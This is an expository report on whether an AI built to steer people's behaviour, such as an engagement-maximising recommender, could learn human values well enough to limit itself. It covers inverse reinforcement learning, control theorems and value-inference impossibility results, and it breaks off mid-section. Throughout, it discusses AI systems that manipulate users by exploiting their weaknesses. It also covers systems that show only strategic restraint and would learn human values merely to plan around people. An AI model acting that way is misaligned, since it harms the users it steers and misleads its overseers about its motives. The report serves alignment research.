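# Whether an AI that models people in order to control them could learn human values well enough to limit itself

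## The question, the argument and the terms it needs

In this report, a *controller* is an AI system whose objective rewards it for steering what people do, believe or want. A video service succeeds only if viewers keep watching, a sales agent only if customers buy, and an automated negotiator only if the other side signs. The term covers ordinary recommendation software as well as the far more capable systems that AI safety researchers worry about.

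An AI that controls people has to predict how they will react, and their reactions depend a good deal on what they care about. So the AI might learn to represent human values as a by-product of learning to control people. Its builders might then connect that representation to its decisions, so that harm to people counted against an option. This would work only if learning to control people gave the AI a good enough concept of their values, and if that concept limited what the AI did.

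Researchers disagree about whether such an AI would learn human values and whether learning them would lead it to limit itself. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, argued that any model with enough general predictive power must have human values embedded in it somewhere, since values are part of what makes people behave as they do. On this view, the hard part is finding them. Many pessimists accept that an AI would learn human values but deny that it would limit itself as a result. One reply in a forum thread, *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, holds that an unaligned system would almost certainly learn human values but would use that knowledge only to plan around people. Others doubt that an AI would learn human values at all, because a system can predict people's choices very well without distinguishing the choices they stand by from those they regret.

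### An invented example

Suppose a video service earns reward whenever a viewer, Mara, keeps watching. The service can offer her a film she would later consider worth watching, a series that ends every episode on a cliffhanger, or nothing. The example and its numbers are made up.

| Option | Chance that Mara keeps watching | Worth to Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Film | 0.5 | +3 |
| Cliffhanger series | 0.8 | −2 |
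| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The worth figures already average over whether she stays or leaves. The controller picks the series because 0.8 is the largest number in the column it is rewarded for. Suppose we add a rule that the controller must not leave Mara worse off. This rules out the series, and the best remaining option is the film. Choosing the film lowers the controller's score by 0.3, from 0.8 to 0.5, and raises the worth to Mara from −2 to +3.

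*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) describes the closest published model, a simulated video recommender with 150 artificial users and 1,000 candidate videos a day. The videos vary in how well they match each user's preferences and how much they exploit the user's weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. A recommender that knew everything about its users and maximised complete viewings got them to finish about 77% of its videos, with an average value to them of −2.4. When the recommender instead chose the video each user would prefer, users finished about 46%, with an average value of around +3.

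The conflict can arise even when a platform sincerely tries to make its users happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models such a platform, which sees only how long users stay. Each user has an impulsive side, which moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a reflective side, which decides the rest of the time. More engagement can then mean a happier user or a less happy one, depending on the content. The paper compares the first case to refilling a guest's bowl of salad and the second to refilling the potato chips.

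Real feeds show something similar. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected tweets for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they took the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The ranking favoured angrier and more partisan tweets, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 and found people who kept engaging with low-quality posts while wanting better ones. The researchers had screened out volunteers without this gap, so the interviews describe it but don't measure how common it is.

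### Terms

A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action an agent takes in each situation. The service's policy determines what to show Mara and when, and Mara's determines when she keeps watching. The *human model* is whatever inside the controller lets it predict how people will respond, so at a minimum it approximates Mara's policy.

A person's policy depends on a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. The planner is the process, rational or biased, that turns the reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. With a perfectly rational planner, Mara would always choose the film. Hers is biased by cliffhangers, so the same reward function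 leads her to watch the series on some evenings.

A *preference* is what a person wants or chooses at a given time, and influence can change it. A week of trailers, for example, may make Mara eager to watch the series. Her *values* are what she would endorse wanting if she were well informed, had thought it over and were not being manipulated, and the figures +3 and −2 represent them. A survey answer like those Milli and Kim gathered falls between the two, because it is more considered than a click but still records what someone wanted on the day of the survey.

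*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) extends this distinction by arguing that a preference, in the economist's sense, only ranks two options and leaves out why one comes first. People rank options for reasons, and those reasons draw on concepts such as honesty, health or beauty. A model that stores only the rankings will struggle to extend them to new options in ways the person would accept. The paper also gives reasons to doubt that one number can always express what an option is worth. Someone choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a comfortable country without political freedom may think that neither is better, but that they aren't equal either. Using numbers like Mara's +3 and −2 assumes that such cases don't arise.

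A *value concept* is a representation inside a system that tracks people's values and that other parts of the system can use. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of Mara would not be a value concept, because it would contain all the information about her values but no decision rule could extract it.

### Restraint from inside and outside

A controller might offer Mara the film for different reasons. *Self-limitation* is restraint that occurs because a value concept counts against some of the system's own options, as when the controller rejects the series because it would leave her worse off. *Strategic restraint* is restraint a system shows only because harming or angering people would set back its own goals. If the series made Mara cancel her subscription often enough to lose more than 0.3 in future viewing, a controller with no regard for her would choose the film. Or the operator may have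 removed the series from the catalogue, in which case the limit comes from outside the controller.

All three controllers show Mara the same film on an ordinary evening, so telling them apart requires changing the circumstances. Strategic restraint disappears if Mara is locked into her subscription, and the outside limit disappears if the series is put back in the catalogue. Self-limitation persists through both changes and should end only if there is evidence that the series does Mara good.

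In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith makes a related distinction between controlling an AI's options and controlling its motivations. He argues that much of the safety gained by controlling motivations would come from motivations to reject particular actions. This is a more modest aim than a system that shares people's long-term goals, and it is the kind of restraint this report considers.

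### Inferring wants from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function written by a designer and searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead infers the reward function from an agent's behaviour. It is one kind of *value learning*, which covers any method by which a system learns its objective from evidence about what people want.

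Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem and three algorithms for it. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains their approach with the case of a car driver. Describe each moment on the road by a few features, such as the car's speed or its distance from the nearest pedestrian, and assume that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown, so begin with random ones and a random driving policy for comparison. Then:

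1. Find the weights under which the human's recorded driving outscores the comparison policies by the widest margin.
2. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for those weights.
3. Add that policy to the comparison set and repeat.

The final weights estimate how much the driver cares about pedestrians relative to, say, speed. Unlike a record of steering movements, they can also apply to roads the driver never drove on.

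For a small world with a known policy, Ng and Russell proved exactly which reward functions fit. Let R list the reward of each state, P₁ the chances of moving from state to state under the observed actions, Pₐ the same chances under some alternative action a, and γ the discount on later rewards. The observed policy is optimal if and only if, for every alternative a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state if the agent keeps acting as observed. The condition therefore requires that the observed action lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as any alternative would. Many reward functions satisfy it, including the function that is zero everywhere, which always does because it makes all behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and used rules of thumb to choose among the solutions, preferring rewards that clearly separate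 the observed action from the next best, and small rewards that are zero in most states.

All this assumes that the agent acts optimally, which people don't. The usual fix is to assume *noisy rationality*, under which a person chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the option's value to her, including what it leads to later, and β is how reliably she chooses the better options. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows, her probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. If she has only two options and their values differ by 1, she picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3.

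An observer can use the formula to infer values from choices. If someone chooses tea over coffee on eight mornings out of ten, the odds are 4 to 1, so β times the difference in value equals ln 4, or about 1.4. Tea is worth about 1.4 units more to her than coffee if β is 1, but only about 0.46 units more if β is 3.

There is a principled case for this formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proves that the exponential rule is the distribution of choices that meets a person's standard for "good enough" while assuming nothing else about her, with a lower β for a person who tolerates more error. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and according to Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, they still typically convert those judgements into rewards with this formula and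 a single fixed β.

Noise alone cannot explain why a person would usually choose what she values less. For any positive β, the formula rates the option she chooses more often as the one she values more. If Mara picks the series on most evenings, the formula will rate it above the film, however much she regrets it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how much such errors matter by simulating agents with known biases, such as short-sightedness or misplaced optimism, and inferring their rewards. Treating a biased agent as merely noisy could do worse than making no inference at all. With the right model of the bias, though, inference from some biased agents worked better than inference from perfectly rational ones, because their mistakes varied with what they wanted. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) is more favourable to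 the noise model. It reports that an estimated β can stand in for many systematic biases, and that the main danger is setting β too high. Either way, the observer needs some account of the planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot supply one.

### The hopeful argument in five premises

The case that a controller could learn to limit itself needs each of the following:

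1. A system that can steer people towards many ends must be able to predict them.
2. Its predictions rest on what people value, not only on what they will do.
3. That representation is compact enough to locate and use.
4. It can be made to govern the system's own choices.
5. It stays accurate when the system searches hard for options that satisfy it.

The phrase "many ends" matters in premise 1 because a service with a single aim could manage with a table of past clicks. A system that might have to get Mara to watch, buy a bicycle or change her vote has to predict her in situations it has never recorded, so it needs something more general than that table.

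Mara's table raises a difficulty for the optimist at premise 2. The controller chose the series using only the middle column. Its task gave it no need for the right-hand column unless knowing what things are worth to Mara helps predict when she will stay. It probably does help, at least over months, when regret can lead her to cancel her subscription. It is an open question how much it helps, and whether the system learns her values or just her habits of regret.

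On premise 3, Wentworth points out that image networks trained only to predict often end up with a single unit or direction that responds to trees, without being trained specifically to detect them. He puts the chance that broad predictive training yields a similarly simple embedding of human values at about 70%. He is much less confident about premise 4. If such an embedding exists, he sees a 10 to 20% chance that further training on human feedback would make a system act on it rather than model whatever process produces the feedback. Multiplying the two estimates gives 7 to 14%, in line with his overall figure of about 10%. That figure assumes AI development follows its ordinary course, so deliberate work on finding the embedding and getting a system to act on it could raise the chance.

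Carlsmith accepts that a system can know what honesty means without being motivated to be honest. But current models acquire human concepts very early in training, and he thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape the models' goals.

Premise 5 concerns what happens when the controller has more options to choose from. Suppose a thousand options are each truly worth −2 to Mara, and the controller's value concept estimates their worth with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-looking option will score about +1.2 on average, so it will pass the rule against leaving her worse off. The harder a controller searches, the more it favours options that the concept overrates. This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target when a system optimises the measure hard. Carlsmith grants the danger for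 a system that optimises the whole future by a slightly wrong set of values, but argues that a system that only has to reject harmful actions can tolerate more error. The controller in the example falls between the two, since it applies its rule one action at a time but searches a thousand options for whatever the rule allows.

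## Whether controlling people requires a model of them

Premise 1 is that a system able to steer people towards many ends must be able to predict what they will do. This isn't obvious, because some kinds of control work without prediction. A thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting the weather, and a shop can sell more sweets by putting them next to the till, without knowing anything about who will buy them. Several theorems address when control requires a model and how much that model must contain.

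### The good regulator theorem

The best-known result comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to events in a system, as a control tower responds to the aircraft around it. Each pair of event and response leads to one outcome. They called a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator maps each event to one fixed response.

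To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event in ways that lead to two different outcomes. Shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator was not optimal. All the responses it uses for a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without making the outcomes less predictable.

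The paper's title goes well beyond this. Other works have cited the paper more than 1,700 times, according to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, yet readers still dispute whether it proves what the title claims. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that a mapping can be constant. If a video service got its most predictable results by showing everyone the same series, it would count as a model of its viewers while containing no information about them. Low entropy is also an odd standard of success, since a service that reliably drove every viewer away would meet it perfectly. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof lets the regulator see the state of the system directly, so a regulator that merely copied its input would count as a model. Conant and Ashby themselves granted that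 an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is unnecessarily complex.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defends the general claim by changing what counts as having a model. It proves that an outside observer can interpret any successful regulator as holding beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as it receives information. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they belong to the observer's description as much as to the regulator. This result is too weak to support premise 1, which requires the controller to contain information about people that someone could later find there.

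Wentworth's own repair is more useful here because it accounts for a variety of goals. In it, the regulator receives information in two batches. It has to summarise the first batch before the second arrives, and the second determines which task the regulator will face. If storing information is costly, the possible tasks are varied enough and the regulator always makes the best possible decision, then its summary must be equivalent to a full probability distribution over the states of the system, given the first batch.

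Suppose a video service first receives a month of Mara's viewing history, then an instruction to keep her watching, sell her a bicycle or change her vote. The service could put Mara and another viewer in the same category only if none of these tasks required treating them differently.

### What a general agent's choices reveal

No real controller makes the best possible decision every time, so Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume only a certain level of competence. Their theorem has three ingredients.

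- **The environment** consists of a set of states, at least two actions and, for each state s and action a, the probability that the next state will be s′. There are finitely many states, the probabilities never change, the agent can see the current state, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.
- **Goals** start from simple ones, such as being in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a chain, such as getting Mara to the home page and then getting her to watch. Chains can also form either-or goals, where completing any one of them is enough. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain.
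- **The failure rate** δ compares the agent with the best possible policy. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

Write P for one of the transition probabilities. Theorem 1 states that, for n greater than 1, an observer can work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, and that

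|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The bound applies however developers built or trained the agent, and whether or not its choices satisfy the usual axioms of rationality. If P = 0.5, the goal depth n = 101 and the failure rate δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would meet the same bound if it maintained that rate on goals of depth 901. An agent therefore needs an accurate model to meet even this low standard on long chains of goals.

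The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which side it picks. Take the film from the earlier example, which keeps Mara watching half the time, and consider fifty occasions on which the service offers it. Fifty offers make a goal of depth 101. The agent can satisfy the goal in either of these ways:

- take action a at the start, and then have Mara accept at most k of the fifty offers;
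- take action b at the start, and then have her accept more than k.

The agent cannot influence how many offers she accepts, so it can only choose the likelier side, and its first action shows which side it chose. The observer repeats the question with larger and larger values of k. A competent agent chooses "more than 10" when k is 10 and "at most 40" when k is 40. It switches near the number of acceptances it should expect, which is 25 here, and dividing 25 by the 50 offers recovers the probability of 0.5.

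The error arises because an imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. In this case, a failure rate of 0.1 is too low to allow either mistake. At k = 24, the worse side would succeed 44% of the time and the better side 56%, so an agent that chose the worse side would achieve only about 80% of the best possible rate, when it must achieve 90%. The bound of 0.075 is looser than this because the same formula covers every combination of P, n and δ. The proof also needs only a small family of goals like these, so the agent does not have to be good at everything.

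Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. At a goal depth of 50, the mean error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 random steps and 0.034 for agents that had learned from 10,000. The procedure used only the agents' choices, and it worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. But the researchers had built the agents to plan with an internal model, so the experiment does not show that an agent designed without a model would develop one.

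### People as part of the environment

The theorem applies to people if they are part of the environment. If the state is that Mara is on the home page on a weekday evening and the action is to offer her the film, P is her chance of watching it. A controller that can reliably complete long chains of goals involving Mara must encode her reactions in its policy, so it has a human model in the sense used here.

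People fit the theorem's assumptions badly, though. The procedure returns the agent to the same state fifty times, but Mara's state will have changed by the fiftieth evening. She may have tired of the offer or noticed that someone is testing her. Her chance of accepting changes, whereas the theorem assumes a stationary world. Adding her memories to the state description would keep the probabilities fixed, but then no state would ever recur and the number of states would be unlimited.

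A service with millions of users can partly avoid this problem by treating similar viewers as repeated trials. Its policy would then encode how viewers like Mara tend to react, which may be enough to steer most of them but falls short of a model of Mara herself.

The assumption that the agent sees the whole state also fails, because a service cannot see its viewers' moods. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) drops this assumption and the assumption that the agent never acts at random. Randomness makes the estimate less accurate. For fifty offers of the film and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound rises from 0.075 to about 0.12. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent that chose between the two sides of every either-or goal by tossing a coin would always reach at least half of the best success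 rate, but its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough for agents that do not randomise. Suppose an optimal agent must choose between two goals: getting Mara to accept the cliffhanger series several times in a row, or getting her to refuse it once. She accepts with probability 0.8, so the probability of one refusal is 0.20. The probability of seven acceptances in a row is about 0.21, and of eight about 0.17. The agent therefore chooses seven acceptances over one refusal, but one refusal over eight acceptances. From these two choices alone, we can infer that her chance of accepting is between 0.796 and 0.812.

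The result for hidden states requires the goals to refer to the true states, including those the agent cannot see, so an agent may achieve a goal without ever finding out. This condition matters a great deal for premise 1. If the goals refer only to observations, the proof no longer works. In a world where every state looks the same, for example, an agent could be optimal for such goals without knowing anything about the world.

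A video service typically earns its reward from clicks and viewing time, which it can observe directly. It can get good at producing them without encoding how often a cliffhanger leaves a viewer miserable. A controller that could make people feel confident or ashamed on request would have to encode how likely those feelings are, but its developers would need some way to measure the feelings in order to train it.

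Cifuentes also warns that the result may fail if the agent loses something by being slow. In the proof, an agent that cannot see where it is wanders at random until it reaches the right state, which does no harm when there is no deadline. Salespeople and negotiators have deadlines, and so would controllers doing their work.

### Controllers that can do with less

Even a general controller can miss rare reactions. Suppose that one offer in a hundred makes Mara cancel her subscription. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.015, which is larger than the 0.01 probability of cancellation. In the fifty-offer procedure, an optimal agent would choose "no cancellations" over "at least one", just as it would if cancellation were impossible. A controller could therefore fail to learn about its most serious harms, since these may affect only a few of the people it deals with.

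An agent whose goals all concern the very next step needs no model of this kind. Theorem 2 of Richens and colleagues shows that the policy of an optimal agent with such goals puts no limits on what the transition probabilities could be. The agent needs to know only which action is best for each target. If the service only aims for Mara to be watching one step from now, it has to rank the series above the film, and it would make the same choice whether the chances were 0.8 and 0.5 or 0.08 and 0.05. The proof uses the case where all actions have the same effects, so any policy is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

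A service with one long-run aim, such as maximizing the hours Mara watches over a year, has to look ahead, but only at things that affect her viewing. It could do this without a model, by learning from experience how much each offer adds to her long-run viewing in each situation. If it plans with a model, the model can be very incomplete. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that models in general capture only what serves their purpose. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) worked out how much a planning system's model can leave out.

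Their principle uses value functions, which in this technical sense have nothing to do with human values. A value function v gives each state a number for the reward still to come. To evaluate a policy π, a planning system repeatedly computes

E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)],

where A is the action that π chooses in state s, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state according to the model and γ is the discount on later rewards. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same result for every combination of the two. The system can then swap one model for the other without affecting its plans.

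The service can hold Mara's attention night after night without representing how she feels the next day. Suppose that after an evening with the series, she wakes up regretful 70% of the time and content 30% of the time, and that the service receives reward only when she watches. If regret doesn't affect her later viewing, both kinds of morning have the same value in reward, say 5 points, so the expected value is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 5. A model with the two probabilities reversed also gives 5, and so does a model that leaves out her mornings.

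Now suppose that regret makes her watch less, so that a regretful morning is worth 3 points to the service and a content one 6. The true model gives 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.9, while the model with the chances reversed gives 5.1 and so overrates the series. The service now has a reason to get the chances right, but it only has to represent a kind of morning after which Mara watches less. If a head cold reduced her viewing as much as regret does, and the same offers worked best in both cases, a single state in the model could stand for both.

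Each new aim adds a value function and can rule out models that were good enough before. For example, a service that also earned reward when Mara recommended it to a friend over breakfast would have to distinguish regret from a cold. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and value functions can only shrink the set of adequate models, and that eventually only the true model remains, if the system can represent it.

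They also calculate how fast the set of adequate models shrinks when the rewards are known. In a world with 10 states and 3 actions, the transition probabilities contain 270 free numbers. If the system has to evaluate all three actions correctly under five independent value functions, the adequate models can differ in at most 150 dimensions. Ten independent value functions determine the transition probabilities completely.

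Limited capacity is another reason for a narrow controller to leave things out of its model. In small test problems, Grimm and colleagues found that value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict every transition, especially when the models had little capacity. They also interpret MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing system, as an application of value equivalence. A service with limited capacity might therefore perform better by ignoring Mara's mornings if they don't affect its objective.

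### Which controllers the premise covers

How much information about people a controller needs depends on how many aims it has, how far into the future those aims extend, and what they are about.

| The controller's aims | What it has to capture about people |
|---|---|
| An immediate response | Which option works best |
| One long-run result | Whatever affects that result |
| Many multi-step goals about observable behaviour | The chances of each reaction, if its observations capture the whole state; otherwise the answer is open |
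| Many multi-step goals that include what people feel or believe | The chances of producing those feelings and beliefs as well |

Recommendation software with a fixed engagement target mostly belongs in the first two rows, where premise 1 gives little reason to expect a rich model of humans. An assistant built on a language model is more likely to have one, since one user may ask it to tutor a child and the next to negotiate a contract. Experiments also find that language models represent their users. Premise 1 is well supported for controllers this general, though the theorems' guarantees cover only common reactions in a simplified world.

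The premise also gives the optimist only limited support. Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem shows that the agent's policy contains a world model, but does not show that the agent uses it to plan. By asking the agent enough questions, an observer could extract Mara's chance of accepting an offer even if no part of the agent represented Mara. Even accurate numbers would describe how she reacts without settling what she values.

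## Why predicting choices does not settle what people value

Premise 2 is that a controller's predictions rest on what people value, and not only on what they will do. Armstrong and Mindermann considered a case favorable to this premise, in which an observer already knows a person's whole policy and so can predict what she would do in every situation. They proved that the observer still cannot work out what she wants unless it also makes assumptions about what she wants or how she errs.

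A *decomposition* of a policy π is any planner p and reward function R for which p(R) = π. Many different pairs produce the same π.

Suppose Mara finishes an episode at eleven at night. If it ends on a cliffhanger, she watches the next one. Otherwise, she goes to bed. Perhaps she picks the option she values most, and resolving a cliffhanger is worth 2 to her, sleep 1, and any other episode 0. Or perhaps sleep is worth 1 to her and every episode 0, but she can't resist a cliffhanger. Both explanations predict her behaviour perfectly, but a controller that must not leave Mara worse off may show her cliffhangers only if the first is true.

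### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Theorem 1 of the paper states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π for every reward function, including R. Mara's behaviour is therefore compatible with wanting to sleep, to be exhausted or to collect stamps. Some of these explanations require a very strange planner, but nothing she does can rule out such a planner.

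A cautious controller cannot rule out a serious mistake by hedging between reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the controller does, its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function. The controller cannot exclude that reward function, because every reward function fits the person's behaviour.

Three of the false decompositions are especially easy to build, because they use the policy itself as raw material:

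- **An indifferent planner with zero reward.** The planner ignores the reward function and outputs π. On this account Mara wants nothing.
- **A greedy planner with a reward for whatever she does.** The reward is 1 for the action she takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Mara wants exactly what she does and never errs.
- **The negation of the greedy pair.** The reward is −1 for the action she takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the lowest. Mara always does what she least wants.

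The paper calls these pairs degenerate. Reversing the true pair gives another false one. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats a reward function as p would treat its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If Mara really wants sleep but is weak against cliffhangers, then under the reversed pair she wants to stay up and picks the option she wants less every night, except after a cliffhanger.

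The table applies each explanation to a controller that chooses how the episode ends and must not leave Mara worse off than a quiet ending would.

| Explanation | Worth to Mara if it ends on a cliffhanger and she watches on | Worth to Mara if it ends quietly and she goes to bed | Does the rule forbid the cliffhanger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants sleep, weak against cliffhangers | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Loves cliffhangers, chooses well | 2 | 1 | No |
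| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | No |
| Wants whatever she does | 1 | 1 | No |
| Always does what she least wants | −1 | −1 | No |
| Wants to stay up, usually picks the worse option | 0 | −1 | No |

All six explanations predict Mara equally well, but only one gives the controller any reason to hold back.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Most of these explanations look absurd, and an observer might hope to discard them by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a complete description of something. They then reason as follows:

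1. Any pair that fits the policy also generates it, since one only has to apply p to R. This takes little extra code, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the policy.
2. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy plus a little extra code.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the shortest that fit.

As a made-up example, suppose the shortest program for Mara's policy is 1,000,000 bits long and each of these additions is 100 bits. Then every pair that fits the policy is at least 999,900 bits long, and the degenerate pairs are at most 1,000,100 bits.

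The reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs, so if the true pair takes 1,050,000 bits to write down, the reversed one takes about the same. Which of them is slightly shorter depends on the programming language rather than on Mara.

All this has been proved for programming languages that can express these operations briefly. The condition matters because someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true pair, though they would have to know the true pair already.

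Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, but they state this as a conjecture. By a "reasonable" pair they mean one that fits human judgements about rationality, which nobody has managed to formalise. Such a pair has to contain a lot of detail about biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each price was a mistake, while the policy contains only the price. They also see the long failure to find a simple rule for separating wants from errors as evidence for the conjecture, though not proof.

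If the conjecture is true, an observer who prefers simplicity will favour the degenerate pairs. Even if it is false, the observer has no good reason to prefer the true reward function to its opposite.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem. Counting running time penalises the greedy pair, which has to run the policy once for every available action, but the indifferent pair is about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex excludes all three pairs, but it should still allow mixtures that use one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

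The proof leaves out a consideration that favours the optimist. A real controller never has the whole policy, so it must predict people in situations it has not seen, and knowing what they want can help. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same contrast in economics. A statistical summary of behaviour does not require assuming that people are rational, but it cannot show whether a new policy would make them better off, and it struggles with policies that have no close precedent. Denmark, for example, had taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Economists therefore inferred car buyers' preferences under the high tax and used those preferences to predict behaviour under lower taxes.

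The need to generalise may lead a controller to represent what people want. But generalising well cannot show it whether people want an outcome or want to avoid it, because the reversed pair makes the same predictions as the true one in every situation, including new ones.

### What a controller learns by experimenting on people

A controller can experiment as well as watch. The video service can vary the endings of episodes, make offers at different hours and see what changes. This variety helps if the person is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann note that observing an optimal agent in a rich enough range of environments removes all but harmless ambiguity about its reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) builds on this idea with a learner that puts another agent into different environments to learn its reward. But the paper assumes that the agent is noisily rational, so the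 learner is given the planner in advance.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general limit on passive observation. If two possible worlds produce identical records but require different actions, any method based on the records will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, no matter how many records it has. The paper lists three kinds of evidence that could distinguish the two worlds: reliable statements of preference, interventions, and justified restrictions on which worlds are possible.

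Interventions help tell the two worlds apart only if people in them would respond differently. The policy in Theorem 1 already covers every situation a controller could create, including those in which it manipulates or coerces people. Experiments can at most fill in this policy, and the theorem assumes it is already fully known. Because the policy covers manipulation and coercion, the same framework can also define when a system has overridden what someone wants.

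Suppose that at six in the evening the service offers to turn itself off at eleven, and Mara accepts. Her choice suggests that she wants sleep, but she might also love cliffhangers and underestimate, at six, how much she will enjoy them. To conclude that she wants sleep, the controller has to assume that calm choices made in advance reveal her wants better than choices made in the moment. That assumption is sensible, but none of her choices can confirm it. Asking her does not avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and the controller has to assume that she reports her wants accurately.

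### Assumptions that people share

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that inferring what people want also requires *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what counts as wanting or erring, which behaviour alone cannot supply. They do not conclude that inferring wants is hopeless. People regularly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. If Mara stays up until two, misses her train and curses herself, most of her friends will say she should have gone to bed. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations.

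Some normative assumptions are easy to accept. Assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by choosing at random rules out the reversed reward function and the account in which Mara always does what she least wants. Assuming that people want something, and sometimes fail to get it, rules out the other two degenerate pairs. These assumptions don't settle whether Mara loves cliffhangers or has trouble resisting them. That takes more detailed assumptions about regret, impulse and calm choice, on which people agree less. The paper cites research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. It also cites research in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known decision puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

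Practical systems build such assumptions in. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts with a list of the values that matter in a setting and assumes that these values are the main influence on behaviour. The method then learns what each value means in that setting and how much weight each agent gives it. The researchers tested it on simulated firefighters and on route choice in a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

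Assuming that people choose well can produce very useful results when they do. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Drivers are fairly good at choosing routes. The assumption is least safe for a controller that benefits from people's weaknesses, because the choices it observes include mistakes it has encouraged.

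### How accurate the assumptions have to be

Any assumed planner will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how easily a small error in the planner causes a large error in the inferred wants. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies this with an observer who assumes one function from rewards to behaviour while the person uses another. The observer looks for a reward function that, under its assumption, fits the behaviour it sees. The assumption is *robust* to the mismatch if every reward function that fits is close enough to the person's true one.

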